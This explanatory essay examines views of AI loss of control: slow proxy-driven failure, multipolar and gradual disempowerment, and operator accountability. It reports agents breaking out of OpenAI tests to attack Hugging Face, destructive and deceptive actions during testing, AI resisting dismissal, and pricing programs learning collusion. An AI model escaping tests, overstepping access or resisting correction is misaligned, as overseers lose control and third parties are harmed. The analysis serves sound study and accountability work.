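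Machine learning widens this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. Christiano expects companies, police forces and legislators to use it to pursue proxies that work well at first. Profit is a fair guide to what customers value until the easiest way to raise it is to manipulate customers or capture the regulator. Police can reduce complaints at first by preventing crime, and later by suppressing the complaints. Investors who want to do good with their profits are surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have done good.

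In Christiano's scenario, people at first repair the damage by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for them to do this unaided, so they hand the repairs to AI, which needs its own measurable target. By then, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" also oppose any large reform. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer for a while.

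In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave two reasons why people couldn't simply go back. Suppose they have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They have no other way to get the work done, and the employees are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to dismiss them. The second reason describes resistance to correction, which defines a takeover, so Christiano's slow failure ends much closer to a takeover than it begins.

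Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, emphasises competition more. In his main story, companies buy software that manages their staff. Those that automate fastest win business from the rest and increasingly trade with one another, forming what he calls a production web. They sell people excellent goods at very low prices, so it is almost impossible to prove in court that they are doing harm. Even their own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone understands the danger, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and the companies gradually use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

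Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports until some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies and others have to follow or fall behind. The ending is the same each time, so Critch suspects that fixing a single company or AI system would not prevent it. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others and it hardly matters who is in front. Competition acts as a control loop like the ones Chin and colleagues describe, because it penalises any company that slows down, but nobody has set its goal.

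It is less clear how much of the harm comes from competition. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it presumably wouldn't use up the air they breathe. Critch's companies don't quite do what their shareholders want, because their real objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that early versions of the software tuned for productivity, so part of the disaster comes from a faulty proxy. Competition could cause some of the damage by itself, much as fishing fleets can empty a sea although every owner wants the fish to last. But a treaty might be enough to prevent that damage, and people have sometimes agreed on treaties.

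### Economies, cultures and states that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The second is that institutions need people to do the work, so they have had to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If AI does the work more cheaply, the second reason disappears, and deliberate steering gets weaker too.

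| | Why it has served people so far | What changes when AI does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, whose wages make them customers | Less money goes to workers, so companies have less reason to make what people want |
| Culture | Ideas need people to spread them, and ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | Machines can create and spread ideas, including ones that harm people |
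| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate | AI profits provide the taxes and machines do the policing, so refusing achieves less |

According to the figures they cite, about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. They also point to states that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

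Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make a shrinking share of the decisions, and economic growth could hide this for a long time. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In both cases, every AI system can do exactly what its operator asked while institutions as a whole drift away from what people want. If the drift became irreversible, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, at least those holders of the strict view who count passive cases might agree that people had lost control.

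Kasirzadeh had earlier worked with Evans on how feeds might tamper with their users' opinions. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she treats manipulation as one of many smaller harms that could add up, along with false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs. None of these would end civilisation by itself, but together they could weaken institutions and trust between people until a moderate shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes a collapse with no recovery. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis, in contrast to the decisive hypothesis, in which a single event caused by a very powerful AI does the damage.

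A later paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), treats the two ideas as one. It defines gradual loss of control by accumulating damage and a triggering event, but its example is AI taking people's jobs until they can't afford to live. The difference affects which warning signs to look for, because Kasirzadeh's society becomes visibly more fragile, while the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe could look prosperous almost to the end. Kasirzadeh also leaves open how much damage is too much, so her hypothesis is hard to check before the collapse.

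### A firm, its suppliers and its regulator

This could happen without anybody making an obvious mistake. Suppose ten companies make ready meals, and each has an AI system that adjusts its recipes to increase repeat sales. Their suppliers use AI to cut the cost per tonne of ingredients. The food regulator uses AI to decide which factories to inspect, and judges its success by the number of food-poisoning cases. All three measures improve. The meals also get saltier and sweeter, because customers are more likely to buy salty and sweet meals again. Farms stop growing vegetables that the companies no longer order, fresh food becomes more expensive, and families that want to eat well find it harder every year.

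Everyone involved could help, but each has a reason not to. A company that changed its recipes alone might lose $10 million a year to its rivals. If all ten changed together, each might lose only $1 million, and customers' better health might be worth $100 million. So the change is well worth making, but no company can afford to go first. A supplier that went back to vegetables would lose its contract to a cheaper supplier. The regulator could order all ten companies to change, but its target doesn't include illness caused by diet, and moving inspectors onto recipes might let food poisoning rise. The companies would also have a reason to fight the order, since it might cost them $10 million a year in total.

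Kulveit and colleagues argue that limiting AI usually means giving up something valuable, and that the more people give up, the stronger their incentive to get round the limits. Delay makes this worse. An official could read the recipes in the first year, but by the tenth the companies' systems might be changing them daily. The regulator could then keep up only by using its own AI, which would need a numerical target.

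The companies, the suppliers and the regulator all control their own targets, but the family does not control its diet. Someone who holds the strict view could reply that the government can ban the recipes tomorrow. Chin and colleagues, however, distinguish what a person or organisation could do from what it will actually do, and count only the second towards control. For them, a power that nobody will use because the downsides are always slightly too great is like a heater whose owner never lets it run at full strength. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two views, since the *International AI Safety Report* defines control as an ability, whether or not anyone uses it.

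### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might fail to notice or stop this process because the usual defences would weaken together. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies profiting from AI could spend the money on influencing both politicians and voters. Using one institution to repair another can also backfire. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people can still intervene, though they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan.

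Past technology gives some grounds for optimism, because machines that destroyed jobs also led to new ones. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people the more complex ones. AI may take over those as well. Much depends on whether it does. If customers kept paying for human teachers and nurses, for example, people would keep some of their wages, their taxes would still matter to the state, and they could still threaten to strike.

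People might also keep their influence as owners of the companies. Kulveit and colleagues counter with Millidge's comparison to the English landowners who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is a fair warning about relative disempowerment but weaker evidence for absolute disempowerment, since landowners who lost power to factory owners generally still had enough to eat.

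*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, points out that such accounts assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This is a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh, because advanced AI depends on chip factories, power grids and international trade, which a society fragile enough to collapse might struggle to keep going. Progress could then stall early enough for people to recover. The scenario by Kulveit and colleagues is less vulnerable to this objection because it allows the economy to thrive while people's influence declines.

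It would also be hard to tell whether the process had begun. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, which roughly indicates whether people can still understand the law. They concede that many institutions have no outside standard to be compared with, and they list the point of no return as an open research question. Their measures are also proxies. For example, a parliament that tried to make its laws less complex could have an AI write very short laws whose effects nobody could predict.

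### Whether markets and bureaucracies count

The definition that Chin and colleagues use is not specific to AI. Wells Fargo's staff opened fake accounts without AI, and a shopkeeper who loses her customers to a cheaper rival can no longer reach goals that were realistic a year earlier. If such cases count, people have been losing control to markets and bureaucracies for centuries. Chin and colleagues accept something close to this, writing that the potential for loss of control in their sense has "existed for a long time" and that nobody ever has absolute control.

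Watson and Brezovec go further and call control over complex social systems a fantasy, in which case people have no control to lose. Chin and colleagues reply that anyone who can reliably steer such a system towards the results they want is in control of it, if imperfectly. They argue that without the concept of control, we would have no words for the difference between people who can steer and people who can't.

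This definition is so broad that it still leaves open what is special about AI. Christiano concedes that the early stages of his story would look much like corporate lobbying, or like employees serving themselves instead of their employer. Kulveit and colleagues give a better answer, arguing that even brutal states and markets have needed people, which limited how badly they could treat them, and that AI might remove that limit. But their argument is about machines that can do nearly everything, so it gives no reason to think that a news feed today takes away control in a way that a tabloid newspaper did not.

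A more awkward problem is that the definition depends on what people want. Chin and colleagues say that what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depends on the context and on whoever sets the goal. A person with modest goals may therefore be in control when a more ambitious person in the same circumstances is not. Bob, whom a feed turned into a conspiracy theorist, now wants to watch conspiracy videos and can easily do so. Chin and colleagues could say that he has lost control if his new goals no longer serve his higher ones, such as living in a peaceful society. But if the feed has changed his higher goals too, their definition gives little basis for saying that he has lost control, because it does not depend on whether goals are good.

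A defender could narrow the view to cases in which a particular system took away people's ability to reach a goal. That would exclude people whose goals were always out of reach, but not the shopkeeper. It would also leave open who is responsible for the loss. On this view, Wells Fargo lost control of what its staff were doing, but through a target that its own managers had set.

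## The view that the company is in control and answers for the proxy

Wells Fargo's managers chose the sales target, the bank stood to profit from it, and they could have dropped it at any time. The fourth view holds that the same is true of most AI systems that optimise a proxy. Someone at the company picked the proxy, the company earns money when it rises, and its staff can pick a different one. On this view, a company whose feed makes users angrier because anger brings clicks still controls the feed, just as a factory's owner still controls a factory that pollutes a river.

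People who hold the strict view would also say that this feed is under control, but they mostly treat that as a reason to leave it out of the discussion. Those who hold the fourth view want the discussion to start from the company's control, because a company that controls a feed has to answer for what the feed does to people.

### Why the operator answers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of. They call it normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, in that it may change the world a great deal without being anything like a separate species. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and people to spend more and more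 of their working time controlling AI.

The ten-round feed that learned on its own to provoke people is the clearest example of their argument. An engineer chose clicks as the proxy, although the company could have asked readers a week later whether they were glad to have seen the post. Another engineer set the horizon at ten rounds. A manager decided not to pay anyone to check how the feed was reaching its target, and the company kept the advertising revenue. Tschider argues more generally in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people exercise control at every step of building an AI product, from selecting the data to testing and tuning.

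A practical argument for this view is that the operator is usually the party best able to look for side effects, and it will look harder if it has to pay for the ones it misses. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to test for risks and build protections before release.

Some writers think that talk of runaway AI makes it harder to hold companies accountable. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to AI companies calling the agents in the Hugging Face break-in "rogue" or "misaligned". They argue that a model's behaviour results from human processes and decisions, and that an investigator who starts with that behaviour risks building the company's defence. They prefer the term "AI model hazards", meaning ordinary failures of technical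 and operational safeguards.

OpenAI's August post gives an example of the wording they dislike. The OpenAI summary of the incident describes models "operating under reduced safeguards" that took misaligned actions, without mentioning who had reduced the safeguards. (The company did acknowledge elsewhere that it had done so on purpose.)

Houser (2026) goes further in *The Other AIs*, arguing that the industry has encouraged awe at its own technology for years because awe attracts funding. This claim about motives is hard to check, and even if true, it wouldn't show that the dangers are invented. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, for instance, Archer (2026) rejects the word "rogue" but still thinks that AI systems pose risks.

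### The July test as a management failure

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticised OpenAI on these lines within days of its disclosure. She had been an OpenAI contractor and, before that, had audited high-risk systems, including some in nuclear power plants. She told Booth that the test environment was never truly sealed off, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often "air gap" their systems, physically cutting them off from the internet. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have found a way to do the same, although he didn't know the details of its set-up and considered the testing itself entirely normal.

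An OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Booth, said that models had broken out before and that nobody could patch everything a creative AI can do. This is probably true of a software barrier with a network connection behind it, but much less true of a computer with no connection. OpenAI could have cut the connection, but it avoided the inconvenience of having staff load in advance any software the models might need.

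Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days between the first warning signs, on 26 May, and the discovery of the last running copy of the research model. On several dates in between, staff let a test continue or restarted one. They conclude from this that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. Their timeline is unfair to the staff who let the June run continue, because its entry for the alert of 27 June lists the numbers of agents and messages that the outside investigators gave for the board in July. Those staff had seen much less.

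Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that OpenAI did not protect its tests adequately, that known methods would have prevented the break-in, and that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do. But they deny that preventing such incidents is just a matter of applying thirty-year-old security methods. They think that as agents become more capable, people will be able to control them only by investing enough in new methods of control.

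They also acknowledge that in 2025 they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The second mistake is a problem for the fourth view. The 2025 essay was about what people can control, but OpenAI's ability to stop its agents didn't make Hugging Face any safer, because OpenAI didn't use it.

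### Unable and unwilling

People who hold this view distinguish between an operator that cannot stop a system and one that chooses not to. A company cannot stop a program that has copied itself onto thousands of strangers' computers. But if it knows what its feed is doing to people, could change the feed the same day, and keeps it for the revenue, it is choosing not to stop. They think the same is true of almost every harmful proxy in use today.

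Outsiders can't always tell whether a company is unable to restrain its system or just hasn't chosen to until somebody forces it to act. In November 2026, after videos of Waymo's driverless cars breaking traffic rules spread online, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the cars off the state's freeways. Lansing (2026), in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*, reports that Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets as well, though nobody had ordered it to. Waymo could have done this earlier but had lacked a strong enough reason. OpenAI also found that it could hold back a good deal once it wanted to. In late August, according to Axios, it was still pausing some of its model work and had delayed its next release while it reviewed its safety practices.

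An article in Lawfare explains that a company may be unwilling to take a precaution if it expects to pay less in claims than the precaution would cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $10 million of harm to other people, so it is worth having. If only a quarter of that harm ever leads to a successful claim, the company expects to pay $2.5 million without the safeguard, so skipping it saves $2.5 million. If a new law made claims easier to win and the share rose to three quarters, the company would expect to pay $7.5 million and would buy the safeguard, even though the AI system was the same. Higher liability changes the behaviour of an unwilling operator, but it doesn't help one that has no means of stopping its system.

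The distinction between being unwilling and being unable to take back control becomes less clear over time. The country with the AI-run power grid was unwilling to take it back in the early years and almost unable to by the tenth, because of its own earlier choices. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warn that companies that don't invest in control while it is easy may not have it when it becomes harder.

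### What courts and regulators have done

Some legal cases have already involved companies whose systems did something the companies didn't ask for. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the reduction up to 90 days after buying the ticket. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow claims after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

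In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the airline suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, though he did not find that it had foreseen this particular mistake. He ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is weak evidence about proxies because nobody examined what the chatbot's makers had trained it to optimise. But the tribunal did reject more or less the defence that Nguyen and colleagues worry about.

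RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Department of Justice and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords to help all of them charge more. According to the department, RealPage had promoted its products as a way for landlords to avoid a "race to the bottom" when the market was weak. If so, the company foresaw higher rents and used them as a selling point.

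RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, to train its models only on private data at least a year old, to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms make sense only if RealPage can change how its software sets rents, which the fourth view would predict.

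Holding anyone responsible would have been harder if the software had learned the strategy by itself, as a shop's pricing program might when its rival copies its prices. American law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally doesn't forbid each of them to keep prices high because it expects the other to do the same. Customers would pay just as much, and perhaps nobody would have broken the law. Tschider finds a similar problem across AI products, where people make all the important choices but victims still have very few legal remedies.

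California's suit against OpenAI is the largest test of this view so far. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November 2026. In it, he calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models often took destructive and deceptive actions to complete a task, but removed their safeguards for testing and put them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that OpenAI then ignored or missed signs that the models had got out, and that it broke its own internal policies after assuring the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

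Bonta wants a judge to treat OpenAI's practices as a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that endangers the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta is asking for an order to change those practices and for any profits OpenAI made from them. The case has barely begun, so his claims remain allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened.

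The European Commission is at an earlier stage. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had broken out of tests. Anthropic had disclosed that its Claude model got onto the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers were already disputing whether the EU's AI Act covered such incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that might open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

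The Commission could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but the Act exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would only have to show that the companies should have considered and reduced the danger of an attack, not that they foresaw an attack on a particular victim. If the exemption does apply, the companies may owe nothing under the Act even if they were fully able to prevent the harm.

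### Ignorance and competition as excuses

A company can hardly control a strategy it doesn't know its system has found. Herbosch (2025) notes in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents produce outcomes that neither their developers nor the businesses using them can fully anticipate.

Defenders of the fourth view answer that a company doesn't need to predict the exact route to a harm to be responsible for it. Liability for negligence generally depends on whether someone could foresee the kind of harm. The owner of a fierce dog can't know which visitor it will bite, but can foresee that it may bite someone if the gate is left open. Probably nobody at OpenAI expected its agents to attack another company to study a scorer, but the staff knew that models sometimes left their test environments and that training could reward cheating.

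A company can also choose not to monitor its systems, and then its ignorance of what they did is a weak excuse. Booth's source at OpenAI said that the company carefully monitored what agents did on its coding platform but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that was not monitored by default. After the break-in, OpenAI announced that it had begun to review an agent's whole sequence of actions. Stephen Casper, a policy researcher at Harvard, told Stokel-Walker that he was surprised it hadn't been doing so before.

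That answer works well for the break-in and less well for slow side effects. The makers of the imaginary email assistant that left its users anxious might have surveyed them every year and found no sign of this until the fourth year. That would have been a sensible effort to check, so the company would not have been careless. It may have caused real harm without anyone making a decision that deserves much blame.

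Competition is another excuse. If a company that tests more slowly falls behind its rivals, its managers may feel they have no real choice, like the makers of ready meals who couldn't afford to change their recipes alone. OpenAI's remark about every major lab hints at this excuse, since a challenge that all labs face looks less like one lab's fault.

Courts can hold a company liable for omitting a precaution even if its competitors omit it too. In 1928 two American tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm, having missed the weather warnings because they had no working radio receivers. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time. An appeals court still held the owners liable in a 1932 decision known as *The T.J. Hooper*, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind in adopting an available precaution. Because this kind of liability applies to every competitor, it also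 removes much of the disadvantage of being careful. Kapoor and Narayanan hope that common standards for how AI companies govern themselves would have the same effect.

The excuse of competition is strongest when no company could act alone and no rule yet binds its competitors. Even then, a government could choose to impose one. Someone who holds the fourth view can assign responsibility to that government, but must then give up the simple picture of one operator with a number it could change. The excuse would make little sense in the RealPage case, because the government alleged that the software let landlords compete less.

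### Whether blame shows control

None of these cases proves that the operator was in control at the time, because someone can be responsible for harm without having been in control when it happened. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel is to blame for the crash partly because he was no longer controlling the car. Employers are liable for much of the harm their employees do at work, even when no manager was present. The European think tank interface points out that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves liability from the person in a self-driving car to its manufacturer or software developer once the car is autonomous enough. It recommends treating highly autonomous AI agents similarly, so that liability falls on whoever is best placed to prevent harm.

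Bonta's complaint depends on treating control and responsibility as separate questions. He blames OpenAI for a foreseeable attack, but he also writes of the company's inability to control its models, and the California Attorney General reports that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Two weeks earlier, Nguyen and colleagues had found no evidence that anyone was unable to control the agents. Bonta and Nguyen's group both want OpenAI to answer for what happened, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, whose title includes the phrase "loss-of-control incidents". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* says bluntly that OpenAI lost control of its models and didn't notice for several days.

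A defender can reply that OpenAI had control in the sense that counts, because it could have stopped the agents on any of those days. This reply uses the strict view's definition of control as an ability, which is coherent. But the sleeping driver also had a working brake. It seems more natural to say that he was in control when he decided to drive tired, lost control when he fell asleep, and is responsible for losing it because of that decision. On that account, a company can be wholly to blame for its proxy and still, for a while, not be in control of the system that pursues it. This is consistent with the accountability argument but contradicts the claim that such systems are never out of control.

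The levels of control that Chin and colleagues distinguish fit this account, because OpenAI kept control over whether to run its tests while losing control over what the agents did in them. Operators can likewise have control that users lack. If a feed's owners refuse to change it, its users can do nothing about it unless they persuade a court or a regulator to act, and that works only while the company can still carry out the order.

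## Whether proxies have effects nobody chose: feeds, hospitals, prices and chatbots

People disagree about how often a system finds a harmful strategy that nobody at the company designed or accepted. This is a disagreement about facts, and it arises before any argument over control. Those who blame companies tend to see a manager's decision behind every harmful feed, while Christiano and others expect machines to find strategies that no manager thought of.

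The best evidence comes from social media feeds, a program that selected patients for extra care, software that sets prices, and chatbots. All have had unintended effects, but only some seem to have discovered a strategy.

### Feeds that count reactions

In January 2018 Facebook changed the goal of its feed. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said it would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and relatives. Meaning can't be measured directly, so staff assigned points to people's reactions. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal published in 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Before adjustments for how well people knew each other, four substantial comments from people arguing would therefore earn a post more points than 100 likes.

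The feed could raise this total without a clever strategy. Angry posts attract comments, so a system that predicted comments put them near the top. Any strategy discovered at Facebook was probably found by the publishers and party staff who adapted to the feed. European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards negative messages, and one party's team in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. De Pasquale and colleagues describe creators on other platforms who also move towards emotional or sensational material because it gets a response.

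Facebook's data scientists warned that false, toxic and violent material was unusually common among reshared posts. The company changed the ranking of some political and health posts, but according to the leaked documents Zuckerberg resisted a broader change that might reduce interactions. The Washington Post reported that Facebook stopped counting the angry emoji altogether in September 2020, more than two and a half years after the new ranking began. Users then saw less misinformation and violence, and their activity didn't fall. By then Facebook had accepted the effect, since its staff had known about it for well over a year.

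Leaked documents show what a company's staff believed, but they can't replace a controlled comparison. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports one conducted on Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. Twitter's ranking predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. For each of 806 American users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

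The tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the newest-first feed normally varied). Among political tweets the difference was 0.75. The ranked political tweets were also more hostile to the other side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but they liked the political ones less than those in the newest-first feed, so the ranking wasn't just giving people the politics they wanted.

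Milli and colleagues also ranked the same tweets by a different proxy, whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced the anger, but mostly by removing tweets from the other political side, so even the better proxy had a side effect. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and they looked at each feed only once, so they could not tell whether anyone's opinions had changed permanently.

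A much larger project had already looked for lasting changes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved some users to a newest-first feed for up to three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but the researchers reported in 2023 that there was no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Critics pointed out in 2024 that Facebook was using emergency measures against misinformation for part of the study, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual.

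In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to either the ranked feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, without X's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among participants who had used the newest-first feed before the study, 25% of those who moved to the ranked feed found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Hostility to Ukraine's president was also higher among those who moved, at 41% against 33%. Among users who already had the ranked feed, turning it off did not change either opinion.

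The likely reason is that people had started following new accounts. X's ranking showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users who saw them followed those activists. The researchers found that the newest-first feed would show these users about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would show users who had never switched. Facebook's users in 2020 had already spent years with a ranked feed, so turning it off for three months may have come too late. People who choose a newest-first feed may also differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure, as Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge. The ranking had no detectable effect on which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one.

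Researchers can change people's dislike of the other party, though, when they choose the ranking. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, then moved those posts up or down the feed as people read it. This shifted feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Seeing more of the hostile posts also made people sadder and angrier straight away.

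Some of these harms might appear on a platform without any such ranking. In 2025 Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg simulated a very simple social network on which characters played by a language model could post, repost and follow each other, with no algorithm predicting what each would engage with. The characters still sorted themselves into political camps, a few accounts got most of the attention, and posts from the more extreme characters spread further. A newest-first feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme posts stand out more. Language models may imitate stereotypes of online behaviour, so this is only weak evidence that real feeds would have some of these problems without the proxy.

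The Twitter audit shows that a ranking amplified angry tweets, and the X experiment shows that a ranked feed changed some opinions. Neither is evidence that a system learned to change its users. A program that ranks posts by how likely people are to click them would show people angry posts even if nobody's opinions changed. None of these experiments compared the feed with one whose users' tastes stay fixed, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's test requires.

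Someone may also have chosen the conservative tilt on X. Its ranking made conservative posts about 20% more likely to appear than they were in the newest-first feed, and liberal posts 3% more likely. The difference might reflect which posts get responses, or what the owner prefers. An earlier study found a tilt to the right after Twitter first introduced a ranked feed in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company, which suggests that the owner's preferences are at most part of the explanation.

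### Patients ranked by cost

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give very ill patients extra nurses, appointments and help with their medicines. Places are limited, so many of them use software to find the patients who need one most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and three co-authors examined a widely used algorithm of this kind, which affected millions of people. It used the predicted cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed.

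Sick people cost more, but in the United States, Black patients have on average had less access to care than equally ill white patients, so less money is spent on them. In the hospital that Obermeyer and his co-authors studied, the difference was about $1,800 a year. Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and kidney disease, but one costs $10,000 a year and the other, who finds it harder to get appointments, costs $8,200. A program that predicts costs perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less care in the future because she received less in the past.

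The researchers compared the program's scores with patients' medical records. At the score where the hospital automatically offered extra help, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. They also had worse blood pressure and less well controlled diabetes. If the program had treated equally ill patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those getting extra help, instead of 17.7%.

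Nobody at the hospital had noticed this. The program predicted costs, its proxy, about equally well for Black and white patients, so anyone who checked it against costs alone would have concluded it was fair. Obermeyer and his co-authors found the problem only because they had a separate measure of how ill people were.

The researchers told the manufacturer before publishing. Its staff found the same bias in their own data on 3.7 million patients and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. In tests, this removed 84% of the bias. The repair only required changing the quantity the algorithm predicted. On the day the paper appeared, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the parent of the company that sold the program, and asked it to investigate the program or stop using it. A federal rule later gave American hospitals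 and insurers that receive federal money until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients' care.

The harm was serious, but the program hadn't discovered a strategy. It made one prediction about each patient, and nothing in its training rewarded it for what happened to the patient afterwards. People had chosen costs as the proxy, and that choice, combined with an unequal health system, led to a bias they probably didn't intend. The program still contributed by applying the same mistake to every patient in every hospital that used it, whereas doctors would presumably have made varied mistakes.

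### Prices that rise without an agreement

When a shop leaves its prices to software, the proxy is usually profit, which is roughly what the shop wants, but its customers may lose out. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses "algorithmic collusion" to mean that independent pricing programs in a competitive market learn to charge more than the competitive price. The question is whether they learn this by themselves, as two imaginary shops' programs did in an earlier example, or only when somebody designs them to.

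Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published the best-known experiment in 2020. They put two pricing programs into a simulated market and let them learn by trial and error. Each program estimated the long-run profit from each of 15 prices, given what both sellers had charged the round before. It tried prices at random, updated its estimates and gradually experimented less. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They typically ended up with 70 to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

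The high prices might have meant only that the programs were bad at competing. To test this, the economists forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices returned to their earlier level over the next several rounds, so the cut lost money for the program that made it. Human cartels punish members who undercut them in much the same way, and these programs learned to do it from prices and profits alone.

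They usually took hundreds of thousands of rounds to find it. A shop that changed its prices once an hour would need 57 years to get through half a million rounds. In a review of this research, *Institutional AI* (2026) explains that the stability of high prices also depends on when sellers can change their prices and what they can observe.

German petrol stations provide the best evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017, and stations must report their price changes to the authorities, so economists have an unusually full record of prices. Stephanie Assad and three co-authors didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they assumed it was those that had abruptly begun to change prices more often and respond faster to rivals.

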